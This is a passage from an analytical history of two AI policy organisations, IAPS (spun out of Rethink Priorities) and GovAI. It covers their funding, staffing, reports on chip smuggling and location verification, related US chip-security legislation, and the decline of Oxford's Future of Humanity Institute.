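Shared money mattered less, because Open Philanthropy was already paying for the AI research. RP had used unrestricted donations to begin its work on invertebrates before any large funder would pay for it, and could in principle have supported AI research the same way, but it didn't need to. RP wrote that its longtermism department had not been "notably constrained by funding" in 2022, although other departments had been.

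Most of these benefits come from having the same employer. A team can use RP's payroll and answer to RP's managers whatever name it publishes under. Only the shared reputation depends on the shared name, and a reputation for research on insect welfare may not have been much help to a team trying to reach government officials.

### June 2023: new priorities under the old name

By June 2023 the AIGS team had 11 staff, about as many as in November 2022. Aird described that June how the team's work had changed since 2022. He wrote quickly, left out most of the reasoning, and warned that he wasn't speaking for RP as a whole.

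The team had cut its scattered projects down to four "workstreams", most of which had only begun that spring:

- **Compute governance** had two researchers, Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald, and was hiring a third. They studied the effects of US export controls on chips and what changes to them might be feasible.
- **China** had one, Oliver Guest, who worked on relations between China and the West over AI and on developments inside China.
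- **Lab governance** had three, who looked for safety measures that the leading AI companies could adopt. They planned to describe each measure in tiers, with a cheap version for immediate use and more demanding versions for later, if the risks passed certain thresholds.
- **US regulations** had three, who wanted to build up expertise and contacts in American policy.

Aird also wanted faster results. The team would choose shorter projects, split long ones into several publications, and have each person work on one major project at a time. He thought this was a good idea in any case, but the main reason was that AI policy now moved so quickly that long strategic studies, such as the survey, were out of date when they appeared. RP had spent months on the survey to improve what it called "strategic clarity", and Aird now wanted somewhat less of that and more research that somebody could act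 on immediately.

The team's intended readers were also changing. Aird wrote that public and official concern about AI had grown more than people had expected, and that major domestic legislation now looked more likely to pass and to reduce large risks. He therefore wanted the team to pay more attention to governments and less to AI companies, and to study ordinary legislation as well as national security policy. He called most of these shifts small or moderate and said the team might later reverse them. A third of its researchers were still working on AI companies.

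The team also planned to do more to promote particular proposals, though it would still spend most of its effort on finding out which proposals were best. Aird wrote that this promotion would require a stronger "brand" and stronger connections with important people in AI governance who were not already close to the team's network. No earlier RP document comes as close to explaining why the team might want a new name, but Aird didn't mention a new organisation, and a team can improve its reputation without renaming itself.

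The US regulations workstream planned to spend the next three months mainly advising contacts at think tanks, technical organisations and government institutions, because these contacts had the connections and "mainstream credibility" to influence policy directly. Aird's team evidently thought it didn't yet have enough of either.

Some of this fits poorly with his advice on Hear This Idea, where he warned against rushing towards whatever policy debate was open. He compared this to small children playing football, who all chase the ball and leave nobody in position. He wanted researchers to specialise for years so that they would be ready when the most important decisions came. The four workstreams were a reasonable compromise. Each researcher now had a subject to stay with, although the team had chosen the subjects partly because governments were interested in them that spring.

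RP doesn't seem to have hindered any of this. Aird wrote that decision-makers wanted more work than his staff could supply, and that the team had enough managers and operations support to hire more people if it could raise the money. In its summary of 2023, Rethink Priorities reported that fundraising had become harder and called funding gaps the main limit on its impact. FHI, by contrast, had money at Oxford that it couldn't spend because it couldn't hire. RP's AI team had also narrowed its subjects, sped up its work and turned towards governments while it was still called the AIGS team, at least three months before anybody outside RP heard of IAPS.

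### Why change the name?

RP has given only a short public explanation. After it published its summary of 2023, a reader asked why its staff page listed nobody under AI governance. RP replied that its former AI governance and existential security staff were now working "under a new banner" that was "better positioned to have the impact that RP wants to support". It covered both teams in one sentence and didn't explain what was wrong with the old banner. The rest of this account of RP's motives is inference.

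The most obvious problem was that officials didn't know the name Rethink Priorities. An American official who enforces export controls might want to read about chip smuggling, but would first have to work out why a charity that studied shrimp welfare had written about it. The name "Institute for AI Policy and Strategy" is dull, but it describes what the organisation does. This explanation fits Aird's wish for a stronger brand and the team's reliance on other people's credibility. However, no official has publicly complained about the old name, and RP has published no evidence that it lost readers because of it.

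The team's dependence on Open Philanthropy may also have kept it little known. RP did about a third of its roughly 60 research projects in 2022 on commission, mostly for Open Philanthropy, and wrote that it had most often sought impact by influencing that funder. A researcher whose report goes straight to a grantmaker has no particular reason to become known in Washington. RP recognised that its work might have little effect if Open Philanthropy read it and changed nothing, and that it would have to find other money quickly if Open Philanthropy stopped paying. But RP could hardly have expected a new name alone to remove these risks, and Open Philanthropy kept funding the team after the launch.

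Much of the team's work was also not public. RP kept some of its AI research private because it contained "information hazards", meaning knowledge that could do harm if it spread. It left other work unpublished because a researcher had done it in a hurry for one client, and turning it into a public report didn't seem worth the time. Across RP, a little over half of the research in 2023 was not public. Leaving research unpublished makes it hard for an unfamiliar team to build a reputation, because outsiders can't read the work and judge it. But RP promised both public and nonpublic work in the launch text, so it can't have meant the new name to mark an end to this practice.

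RP was also associated with effective altruism. It announced its findings on the EA Forum, and its researchers used terms such as "theory of victory" and "longtermist" that few officials would have recognised. After FTX collapsed, the association could also be embarrassing. The team's wording changed over the summer of 2023. In June, Aird described its purpose as reducing "catastrophic risks" from AI. In the launch text, RP wrote only of "reducing risks" from advanced AI, and mentioned neither effective altruism nor human extinction. This looks like an attempt to address a broader readership, though an editor could simply have cut the word "catastrophic".

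The new name didn't distance the team from effective altruism for long, if RP hoped it would. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, an article for the news site Semafor, reported on 20 October that IAPS was funded through RP, which she called "an effective altruism-linked think tank", with money from Open Philanthropy. She grouped IAPS with other new organisations that shared a "broad ideological tradition" of worrying about AI more powerful than humans, and argued that lawmakers should also listen to people from outside this bubble. Daniel Colson, who headed one of the others, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, had recently tried to distance himself from effective altruism, so there was some reason in 2023 to play down such ties. But IAPS has named RP as its sponsor on its own website, which would be odd if the aim were to hide the connection.

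The team's wish to be recognisable to officials best explains the split. This explanation agrees with what Aird wrote in June, and a new name can help officials recognise a team. Dependence on one funder and unpublished work also limited the team, but both continued after the launch. RP had also told donors in 2022 that it wanted to be an "incubator" for new projects as well as a research institute. The split fit that aim, since RP encouraged the team to leave and kept providing it with services.

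### The launch

IAPS launched in the last week of September 2023. The best available date is 26 September, when an audio version of the launch text was dated in the feed for its podcast, IAPS's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2023). This is consistent with Matsakis, who wrote in October that IAPS had begun to publish "late last month".

The team now had its own name, website and research agendas. It presented itself as a nonpartisan think tank with staff in San Francisco, Washington, London, Oxford and elsewhere. IAPS (2023) listed four workstreams: AI regulations, compute governance, international governance and China, and lab governance. These were the same as in June, except that two had slightly broader titles. A later version of the launch text drops lab governance and names only three teams, but it still refers to "the above four areas", apparently because nobody updated that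 sentence.

Several sentences of the launch text also predate the launch. In June, Aird had written that the team aimed to "bridge the technical and policy worlds" and to base concrete recommendations on strategic considerations. IAPS stated both aims in nearly the same words. Its refusal to take money from companies was hardly a change either, since Aird had already written that only foundations and independent donors funded the team.

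The rules for donors did change. RP's leaders decide how to divide unrestricted donations among its departments, so before the launch they could have spent some of that money on AI governance. Afterwards RP told donors that it didn't pass unrestricted funds to the projects it sponsored, and that anyone who wanted to support one had to say so when giving. IAPS therefore lost access to unrestricted funds, which RP had advertised to its teams as a benefit a year earlier. The loss was probably small, because the team had relied on grants earmarked for AI from the beginning. In return, donors who cared only about AI could now give to an organisation that worked only on AI.

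Otherwise the team kept its employer, its board and its operations staff, according to IAPS's governance page. In the reply about the new banner, RP described this work as taking place "externally", but it seems to have still counted IAPS as part of itself in its 2023 accounts. It attributed 23 percent of its total spending of about $11.4 million, or some $2.6 million, to AI, and that total excluded sponsored groups such as Epoch and Apollo Research. RP's main funder, Open Philanthropy, also covered IAPS in the same grant as RP's work on animals and global health, *Rethink Priorities General Support 2024* (2024).

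### The first publications

IAPS published four substantial reports in its first five weeks. RP's researchers had been working on all four subjects before the launch, which helps explain the speed.

The earliest, *Deployment corrections*, came out on 30 September. It covers the same ground as the recommendations the lab governance researchers had been preparing in June, on how companies should monitor AI models after release and shut them down safely. It considers what a company should do if it tests and releases a model and only then discovers that it is dangerous. The authors borrowed from cybersecurity, where companies prepare for incidents in advance, and proposed responses ranging from restricting what some users can do to taking the model off the market or shutting it down at once. To do this, a company needs a team with a plan, and its customers need to know beforehand that they may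 lose access. The authors acknowledged that a company can withdraw a model only if people use it through the company's own systems, so most of this is useless for models that anyone can download.

*AI chip smuggling into China* followed on 4 October. Grunewald had been studying the subject since at least June. The report considers two ways buyers linked to China might evade American export controls on a large scale. Many shell companies could each buy a few chips from distributors, or a few firms posing as cloud computing providers could buy large quantities directly from Nvidia and server manufacturers. Limited smuggling was already happening, and the report predicted that it might grow because Chinese demand for chips was rising.

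It was also the most practical of the four reports for an American official. Its six recommendations included a register of chips, a bigger budget for the Bureau of Industry and Security (the agency that enforces the controls), stricter checks by exporters on their customers, and inspections of buyers in Southeast Asia. Aird had asked for this kind of work in June, on a specific problem that a named agency could act on.

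The third report, published on 13 October, had the longest history. In November 2022 RP had listed a study in progress called "Defense in Depth against Catastrophic AI Incidents". Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that a failure in one doesn't lead to disaster. Nearly a year later IAPS published *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*. The subtitle included "a defense-in-depth approach", but the title no longer mentioned catastrophes. The report compares three ways for a company to look for gaps in its precautions: listing the functions that its risk management has to perform, going through each stage of a model's development, or studying the methods that attackers use. It recommends starting with the list of functions, because the US standards agency, NIST, had already published one for AI.

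On 31 October, IAPS published the fourth report, *International AI safety dialogues*. It is about the kind of meeting used in unofficial diplomacy between the US and China over AI risks, which had been Guest's subject in June. The report advises organisers on whom to invite and how to build trust, and suggests keeping who said what confidential. It also warns that such meetings can backfire, for example if participants go home more interested in building powerful AI than in making it safe.

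These reports were all long. The audio versions last between 70 minutes and more than two and a half hours, and the cybersecurity report had 123 footnotes. Aird's call for quick, brief work must have applied mainly to the briefings that IAPS didn't publish, or else the team was still finishing projects from a slower period. Officials weren't the only audience, since two of the reports mainly addressed AI companies and one addressed the organisers of meetings.

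IAPS was also still working through better-known organisations. A person familiar with the matter told Matsakis that IAPS had been coordinating with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that had also received money from Open Philanthropy. Neither organisation answered her request for comment.

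## 2024 to 2026: what became of the two organisations

### GovAI moves to London

GovAI doubled its staff in two years. In its annual report for 2024, it counted about 20 full-time staff at the start of that year and 30 at the end, including people on one-year visits. By the end of 2025 it had 40, and six more were about to start. The research team grew from 11 to 17 that year.

Spending rose faster than staff numbers, from $3.9 million in 2023 to $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. Facilities and equipment accounted for roughly 30 percent of the 2025 increase. They rose from about $0.6 million (about 10 percent of the budget) in 2024 to about $2.4 million (20 percent) in 2025, partly because of the one-off cost of fitting out a new office.

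That office is in King's Cross, central London. GovAI moved its British staff there from Oxford in April 2025 and held a launch party on 5 June. It had stayed in Oxford for more than three years after leaving the university in 2021, but now wanted to be nearer to policymakers, other nonprofits and a larger pool of recruits. In November 2025 it held an event there to mark two years since the first AI Safety Summit. The speakers included the British minister for AI and Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser, who had written GovAI's first doctoral thesis at Oxford.

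GovAI has been fully independent since it left its sponsor, Effective Ventures, in 2024. The change reduced an old conflict of interest. Allan Dafoe, who works at Google DeepMind, had chaired the advisory board, but he and Ajeya Cotra left when it became the governing board. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile of Dafoe calls him a board member, so it seems to be out of date.

After vetting dozens of candidates, GovAI added Jeffrey Ding, its former China specialist, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had dealt with the Faculty of Philosophy on FHI's behalf. They joined Tasha McCauley, Toby Ord and Helen Toner. According to GovAI's list, none of the five works for an AI developer, but all had previously worked for or advised GovAI or FHI.

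GovAI made less progress in finding new donors. In spring 2024 it planned to hire a professional fundraiser, and in early 2025 it was still planning to. It named Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy among its supporters in 2025, but did not say how much each gave.

### The rush for fellowships

In its report for 2024, GovAI wrote that applications for its three-month fellowship had grown more than a hundredfold in three years. It received 9,700 applications in 2024, so it must have received fewer than 97 in 2021 if the claim is correct. That is possible, because GovAI spent much of 2021 leaving Oxford, but 2021 would then have been an unusually quiet year, since more than 250 people applied in 2019. From 2019 to 2024, applications grew about 39-fold, which is still a very large increase.

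Most of the growth came between 2023 and 2024, when applications rose from 670 to 9,700. GovAI took this as a sign of interest in the field and noticed more mid- and late-career applicants. Chatbots may also have made applications easier to write.

GovAI held three fellowships in 2025, two in Britain and its first in Washington. Its director put the number of fellows at 74, but the same report gives 81 elsewhere. The table uses 81 because it fits GovAI's statement that the total rose by 125 percent from 36. The IAPS figures come from its *2025 Year in Review* (2025).

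| | GovAI, 2024 | GovAI, 2025 | IAPS, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at end of year | 30 | 40 | No total given; 10 joined |
| Spending | $6.07 million | $11.9 million | No figure given |
| Fellows | 36 | 81 | 29 |
| Applications | 9,700 | 18,000 | More than 5,600 |
| Applicants per place | About 270 | About 220 | About 190 |
| Papers and reports | 29 | 28 | 8 "major reports" |

GovAI now publishes better evidence of what happens to its fellows than a list of successful alumni. About 60 percent have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, and most of the others are in graduate education, temporary posts or other fields. These figures don't show how many would have found such jobs anyway. GovAI also asked former fellows to estimate the programme's effect, and on average they thought it had advanced their careers by a year and raised their future impact by 50 percent.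 These are guesses by people who had just benefited from the programme and can't know how their careers would have gone without it.

### What GovAI wrote, and who used it

GovAI called 2025 its most productive research year yet, but the number of publications it lists has been roughly level since 2023, while its spending has trebled. It listed 28 papers and reports for 2025. The 2024 list has 29, counting a duplicated paper once, but at least two of those were already in the previous list, which averaged about 30 a year.

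A count of papers doesn't measure their quality or usefulness, and researchers who joined in 2025 may not have finished much yet. Some of the newer work is also more ambitious. Luca Righetti used historical cases, expert judgement and forecasts to build a simple model of what it means for public safety when an AI system does well on a test of biological knowledge. He estimated that if AI enabled another 10 percent of people with a science degree to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Six specialists and five expert forecasters reached similar central estimates, but everyone was very uncertain. A company could use such a model to decide how good a system has to be at biology before it needs stronger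 safeguards.

GovAI also took up economic questions. Amelia Michael compared what a large data centre costs in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates, and found little difference overall. If that is right, American companies must have other reasons for building in the Emirates, such as subsidies or business opportunities.

GovAI's stated purpose changed along with its research. In 2021 it applied for funding mainly to maintain a community of scholars. By early 2025 its mission was to help institutions make better decisions about AI governance, and a year later it was to help "decision-makers navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI". GovAI still trains researchers, but it now says it does so because governments and companies are short of experts.

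It claims that three kinds of decision-makers drew on its work in 2024:

- **The International AI Safety Report.** GovAI says that its director, Ben Garfinkel, and its researcher Sam Manning were among the writers of the 2025 edition. The published report names both as authors, so this claim is correct. But it shows that the report's organisers wanted GovAI's expertise, not that governments acted on what they read.
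- **The EU's code of practice.** The code explains how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Markus Anderljung, who leads GovAI's research, was a vice-chair in the drafting. This gave him a direct part in writing guidance for the companies, which is a stronger kind of influence than a citation.
- **AI companies' safety frameworks.** In these documents, companies define the risks they consider unacceptable and explain how they will stay below them. GovAI gave some companies feedback on their drafts. It hasn't named the companies or said what they changed, so outsiders can't judge this claim.

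GovAI said it had spent "comparatively less time" with American policymakers in 2024, and in 2025 it hired two visiting researchers to work on American policy. For 2026 it planned an office in Washington, about 100 fellows and a course open to congressional staff.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) lists Rebecca Hersman of GovAI, along with two retired generals, on the executive committee of a project about AI and the command of nuclear weapons. Her membership is some outside evidence of GovAI's standing in Washington in 2026. The committee expects to send its recommendations to senior officials by late that year.

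### IAPS turns to national security

IAPS had one main funder in its first full year. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,916,898 in January 2024 and another of $828,049 that April (Open Philanthropy, 2024), about $3.7 million in total. Longterm Wiki's *General support of The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, an entry in a database of grants, lists $272,000 from Jaan Tallinn in 2025 and another $300,000 in matching funds, with RP as the receiving charity. If the entry is right, IAPS had found a second large donor, though Tallinn gave much less than Open Philanthropy.

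Peter Wildeford, who had led RP with Marcus Davis, helped found IAPS and then moved there to work on AI. He was its chief advisory executive, then became chief strategy officer in the second half of 2025. At the end of that year he discussed human-level AI on *The Daily Show*, an American comedy programme, which gave IAPS a much wider audience than the EA Forum did.

The executive director, Jenny Marron, a former official, had joined IAPS in October 2024 to run its policy work (IAPS, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director*). Amanda El-Dakhakhni, who had led the old AIGS team with Michael Aird, took charge of research on AI chips and data centres. By June 2026 IAPS had also hired Leigh Nolan as policy director. She had 14 years' experience of national security work in the US government, including senior posts at the Department of Defense (IAPS, *Leigh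 Nolan Appointed as Policy Director*). IAPS now employed former officials, whereas in 2023 Aird's team had relied on other people's connections to reach officials.

IAPS added ten people in 2025, almost as many as the whole AIGS team had in June 2023. It also published eight major reports in 2025 and counted more than 40 media appearances, in outlets including *The Economist* and *The New York Times*.

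IAPS's language also changed. At the launch, Rethink Priorities gave it the mission of reducing risks from the development and use of frontier AI. By November 2026, IAPS described its work as "practical policy solutions at the intersection of AI policy and national security", and wrote of protecting innovation and of "strategic competition with adversaries who may misuse AI". One of its four original workstreams, on how AI companies govern themselves, is no longer among its focus areas. A team called Frontier Security covers cyberattacks, preparedness and research on making AI secure.

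This is partly a change of vocabulary. IAPS still studies chips and relations with China, as it did in 2023, and still mentions the possibility of superintelligence. Marron wrote in the 2025 review that American policy had moved towards innovation, infrastructure and the spread of AI. A think tank that wanted officials to listen therefore had good reason to describe its work in their terms.

But the wording can also affect the aim. Grunewald's *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception* starts from what the US should do if it is "serious about outcompeting China in AI". Someone who mainly fears an accident with advanced AI might not want either country to race. Aird had already noted this tension in his 2023 remarks on export controls.

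IAPS's legal position changed more slowly than its public image. RP was still its sponsor in May 2026, when O'Brien's policy post appeared. Public sources don't make clear whether the separation planned for that summer took place.

### An example: AI chip smuggling

IAPS's best claim to have influenced legislation is its work on chip smuggling. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) examined how many chips could still get past the US export controls of October 2022 and what the US could do about it. Grunewald and Aird expected smuggling to become more attractive because the legal limit on a chip's performance was fixed, so each new generation would widen the gap between what China could buy legally and what everyone else could buy.

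They thought smuggling was still small in 2023, probably hundreds of chips, though their 95 percent range was 25 to 5,000. For 2025, they estimated how many chips smugglers could move if they aimed for large quantities and the US took no new measures against them. Their central estimate was 5,500 chips, with a range from 150 to 200,000, and they put the chance of more than 25,000 at about 20 percent.

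To reach these numbers, they estimated the effects of the report's two smuggling schemes separately. By their estimate, shell companies placing small orders would bring in 1,500 chips in 2025, and the extra costs would reduce the computing power smugglers got for their money by 20 percent. Cloud companies acting as fronts would bring in 14,000 chips, and the reduction would be only 3 percent. The authors set their overall estimate below the one for the cloud scheme, partly because they suspected that large-scale smuggling was harder than it seemed from a distance.

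The IAPS report was right that chip smuggling to China would grow, but its estimate of the amount was far too low. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, which Grunewald wrote late in 2023 with Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), built on that report. Epoch AI later wrote that the second paper's prediction of larger smuggling efforts "appears to have been borne out". Epoch was once one of RP's sponsored projects, but it based this judgement on investigations by three news organisations.

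In new estimates published in June 2025, Grunewald and Fist thought that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips might have been smuggled into China in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). Their full paper (CNAS, 2025) put smuggled chips at 1 to 40 percent of China's computing capacity for training AI, with a median of 10 percent.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites a still higher estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips over 2024 and 2025. That averages more than 225,000 a year, which is above the top of the 2023 report's range for 2025. All these numbers are uncertain because smuggling is hidden, but only a very large error would bring them down to 5,500.

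The cloud scheme also proved worth worrying about. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the current scandal over Nvidia's chips. Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider in November 2023, a month after IAPS published its report. Megaspeed then had no customers, no experience of running data centres and very little money, yet it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Investigators have not yet established how many chips went to China or what Nvidia knew. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

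### How to check where a chip is

Grunewald and Aird were highly confident in only two of their six recommendations: the chip register, which would let inspectors check some chips at random, and a budget increase of about $50 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security. The six did not include checking a chip's location electronically, which IAPS proposed in 2024 in *Location Verification for AI Chips*.

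The best-known method depends on the speed of light. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so that no other device can answer for it, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. If the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most *c* × *t* ÷ 2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. A chip in Shenzhen couldn't answer a landmark in Singapore that quickly, because the cities are more than 2,500 kilometres apart.

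Cheating is difficult because an owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer, since no signal travels faster than light. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer from the permitted place. IAPS therefore stressed that the method must withstand people with a strong motive to lie about where their chips are.

IAPS thought location data would help regulators find missing chips and decide which owners to investigate. It can't bring back a chip that has already reached China, and it won't reveal that a Chinese company is renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, because the chips are where they should be.

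Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports IAPS's estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. IAPS thought setup might take as little as six months.

### From proposal to bill

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. IAPS says that the bill incorporates its research on location checks, and that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan reflects its recommendations on the same subject.

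The text of the bill is consistent with this. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised version from July 2025, lists "ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server" as an acceptable method, and IAPS had proposed this kind of method. This doesn't prove that IAPS influenced the bill, since other researchers and companies were working on the same idea and no sponsor has publicly named IAPS as the source.

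The draft also makes the method optional. An exporter could instead rely on regular inspections of the buyer's premises, or on an American company certifying that it still controls the chips. The US Commerce Department, which oversees export controls, could approve other mechanisms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in March 2026, and supporters on the committee presented it as a way to carry out the president's plan.

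A second bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would create a programme for people who report smuggling to the government. IAPS says the bill uses its proposal for such a programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026), but it still needed House approval.

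### The objections

The chip industry doubts that the location checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Transformer also reports the objection that major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute replied that Nvidia's documents show the necessary key is already inside its processors. If so, a software update might be enough, though nobody has shown how long it would take to update chips worldwide.

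Nvidia belongs to the association but may not share its doubts. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, he had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to reporters' requests for confirmation. But his account is hard to dismiss, because he was working with the company on the technical details.

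Other critics fear surveillance and compare the bill with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that let the US government read private messages. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, answers that a location check doesn't reveal what anybody is computing. It adds that companies would hold the data and tell the authorities only when they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering.

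The first answer is convincing about the bill itself. But IAPS's own report described a future in which regulators might remotely slow down or lock chips in forbidden places. A foreign buyer could reasonably worry that the bill's system would make such remote controls easier to introduce.

The second answer creates a different problem, because if companies hold the data, enforcement depends on their willingness to report their own customers. McGuire thinks the Nvidia hearings showed the risk of leaving export controls to private companies. It would be difficult for the bill to protect privacy by keeping the data away from the government while also relying less on the sellers' honesty.

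Some also complain that the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections needn't be surprise inspections, so smugglers could prepare for them. She says she has no legal experience, but the point doesn't require any. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird had suggested random inspections for their register.

### Where the bills stand

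The Chip Security Act now depends on the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported in July that the Senate version would probably include it and two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Two days later McGuire wrote that Congress was likely to pass three such measures by the end of the year.

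The administration has already acted on another of the 2023 ideas. Grunewald and Aird had suggested looking into licences for chip exports to the ten countries they thought smugglers were most likely to use. On 16 November 2026 the government began requiring licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, all of which except Brazil were on their list. The new rules also stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of chips that they aren't allowed to buy, which location checks could not have prevented. The government issued the rules days after *The New York Times* published its investigation of Megaspeed, so the scandal may have influenced the decision more than the 2023 report did.

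IAPS had an expert ready when Congress became interested. Grunewald had studied smuggling since at least June 2023, in line with Aird's advice that researchers specialise early and wait for the important decisions. But even if Congress passes the committee's version of the Chip Security Act this month, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require any security mechanism. It could then choose inspections, and the electronic checks that IAPS proposed might never be used.

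## How much of the change came from leaving the host

Since they left their hosts, GovAI and IAPS have hired more people, written more for governments and received far more applications. But they left at about the time politicians began to take AI seriously, when an AI think tank would have found all of this easier under almost any legal arrangement. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, thirteen months after GovAI relaunched and ten months before IAPS appeared. If we only compared each team before and after it left, we would attribute any effects of ChatGPT to the departure.

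### What each explanation predicts

If the host was the obstacle, a team should change soon after it leaves, even if politicians aren't interested yet. The change should be largest in whatever the host controlled, which for GovAI was mainly appointments and grants. A similar team that stayed with its host should struggle to grow even with plenty of money. IAPS changed its name but kept its host, so its departure should have changed it less than GovAI's departure changed GovAI.

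If demand for AI policy drove the change, little should have changed before late 2022. After that, universities, sponsored projects and independent charities should all benefit. The effect should be clearest in things that outsiders decide, such as how many people apply for a fellowship and how often officials ask for advice.

ChatGPT's release is only a rough marker of when demand for AI policy advice rose. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, while GovAI was still at Oxford, so some governments wanted advice well before ChatGPT came out. A change at GovAI before ChatGPT's release could therefore still be a response to demand.

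Both teams also received large grants around the time they left, which makes it harder to tell how much of the change came from leaving. Open Philanthropy also funded several similar groups that stayed in universities, so any difference in how those groups fared is unlikely to be due to a lack of interest from that donor.

### The order of events

GovAI's staffing fits the first explanation fairly well. In its first year outside Oxford, it set up the Policy Team and hosted 12 fellows, compared with five in the summer of 2019. It had also advertised for a chief of staff as soon as it relaunched. ChatGPT's release can't explain any of these changes. The number of core researchers barely changed, though, so at first GovAI mostly gained the freedom to create other kinds of post.

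GovAI's turn towards policy began before the move. In June 2021, Markus Anderljung wrote that the previous one or two years had brought more research with "fairly concrete advice to policymakers". He thought this was mainly because the field was maturing, but also mentioned policymakers' growing wish to regulate AI. The Policy Team gave this work staff and a clear brief, but GovAI was already doing more of it while the Faculty of Philosophy still administered its grants.

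FHI's record after the Faculty froze its hiring is even stronger evidence against the idea that Oxford kept researchers away from governments. In 2021 FHI staff co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain should prepare for extreme risks, and according to Sandberg a government minister mentioned it favourably in a speech. Toby Ord advised the office of the UN Secretary-General. Several junior researchers went on secondment to government to advise on technology policy, as GovAI's staff also did after GovAI left. By the time FHI closed, at least eight of its people had spoken to the British parliament.

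The rise in applications fits the demand explanation much better. GovAI had the same sponsor for almost all of 2024, when applications for its fellowship rose more than fourteenfold. In 2025 GovAI and IAPS attracted similar numbers of applicants for each place, although GovAI was by then an independent charity and IAPS was still a sponsored project, so their legal status can't have mattered much to applicants.

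GovAI was already expanding before it left its sponsor, so independence alone doesn't explain the jump in its spending in 2025, its first full year without one. Its staff grew by half during 2024, a year it spent mostly under Effective Ventures. Independence may have made the expansion simpler to manage.

At Rethink Priorities (RP), the order of events is strong evidence against the idea that leaving the host caused the change. The AIGS team had grown, narrowed its research and turned towards governments before it changed its name to IAPS, and Michael Aird attributed the turn to rising concern about AI. RP then stayed on as sponsor, and for 2025 it still counted IAPS among nine projects it supported administratively and strategically. The "departure" can explain only what a new name, a separate public identity and new leaders made possible.

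### What happened to the institute that stayed

FHI is the closest thing to a control group for GovAI. It had the same Faculty, the same main donor and, until 2021, many of the same people. Its Research Scholars Programme gave young researchers two years at the institute. FHI tried to recruit a new group of scholars in January 2021 and couldn't. Open Philanthropy recommended more money for the programme that spring, but it still took on no new scholars. After GovAI left, it recruited its own research scholars with money from the same donor. This is the best evidence that the host mattered, because both groups had money but only GovAI could readily use it to hire staff.

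The pandemic may not fully explain why FHI could no longer recruit. Universities commonly restricted hiring when it began, but the Global Priorities Institute, in the same Faculty, went on recruiting after FHI had to stop. The Faculty also formally reviewed FHI in early 2022, which suggests that its concern was with FHI in particular.

Ough reports that FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level by June 2022. Tanya Singh left that month, and the Faculty replaced her with an administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. FHI also lost the ability to update its own website that year. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, said it felt like the institute "was dying a slow death".

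These numbers overstate the effect of the freeze, because part of FHI's loss was the departure of GovAI itself, which had been its largest team. Some people also left for reasons that had little to do with the Faculty. One researcher who started in October 2021 cut his hours after a few months and later resigned, because FHI lacked management and strategy and because another organisation had more concrete projects.

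FHI's senior staff considered several ways to save it. Bostrom could have remained in charge of research while a chief executive ran the institute. FHI could have joined one of Oxford's colleges, which are partly self-governing, or moved to the Faculty of Physics. It could also have left the university, as GovAI had done. The talks with Physics failed, and FHI's staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging them, though Ough reports no proof. In 2022 they also hoped for help from the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, who was planning large donations for work on the long-term future, until his company collapsed.

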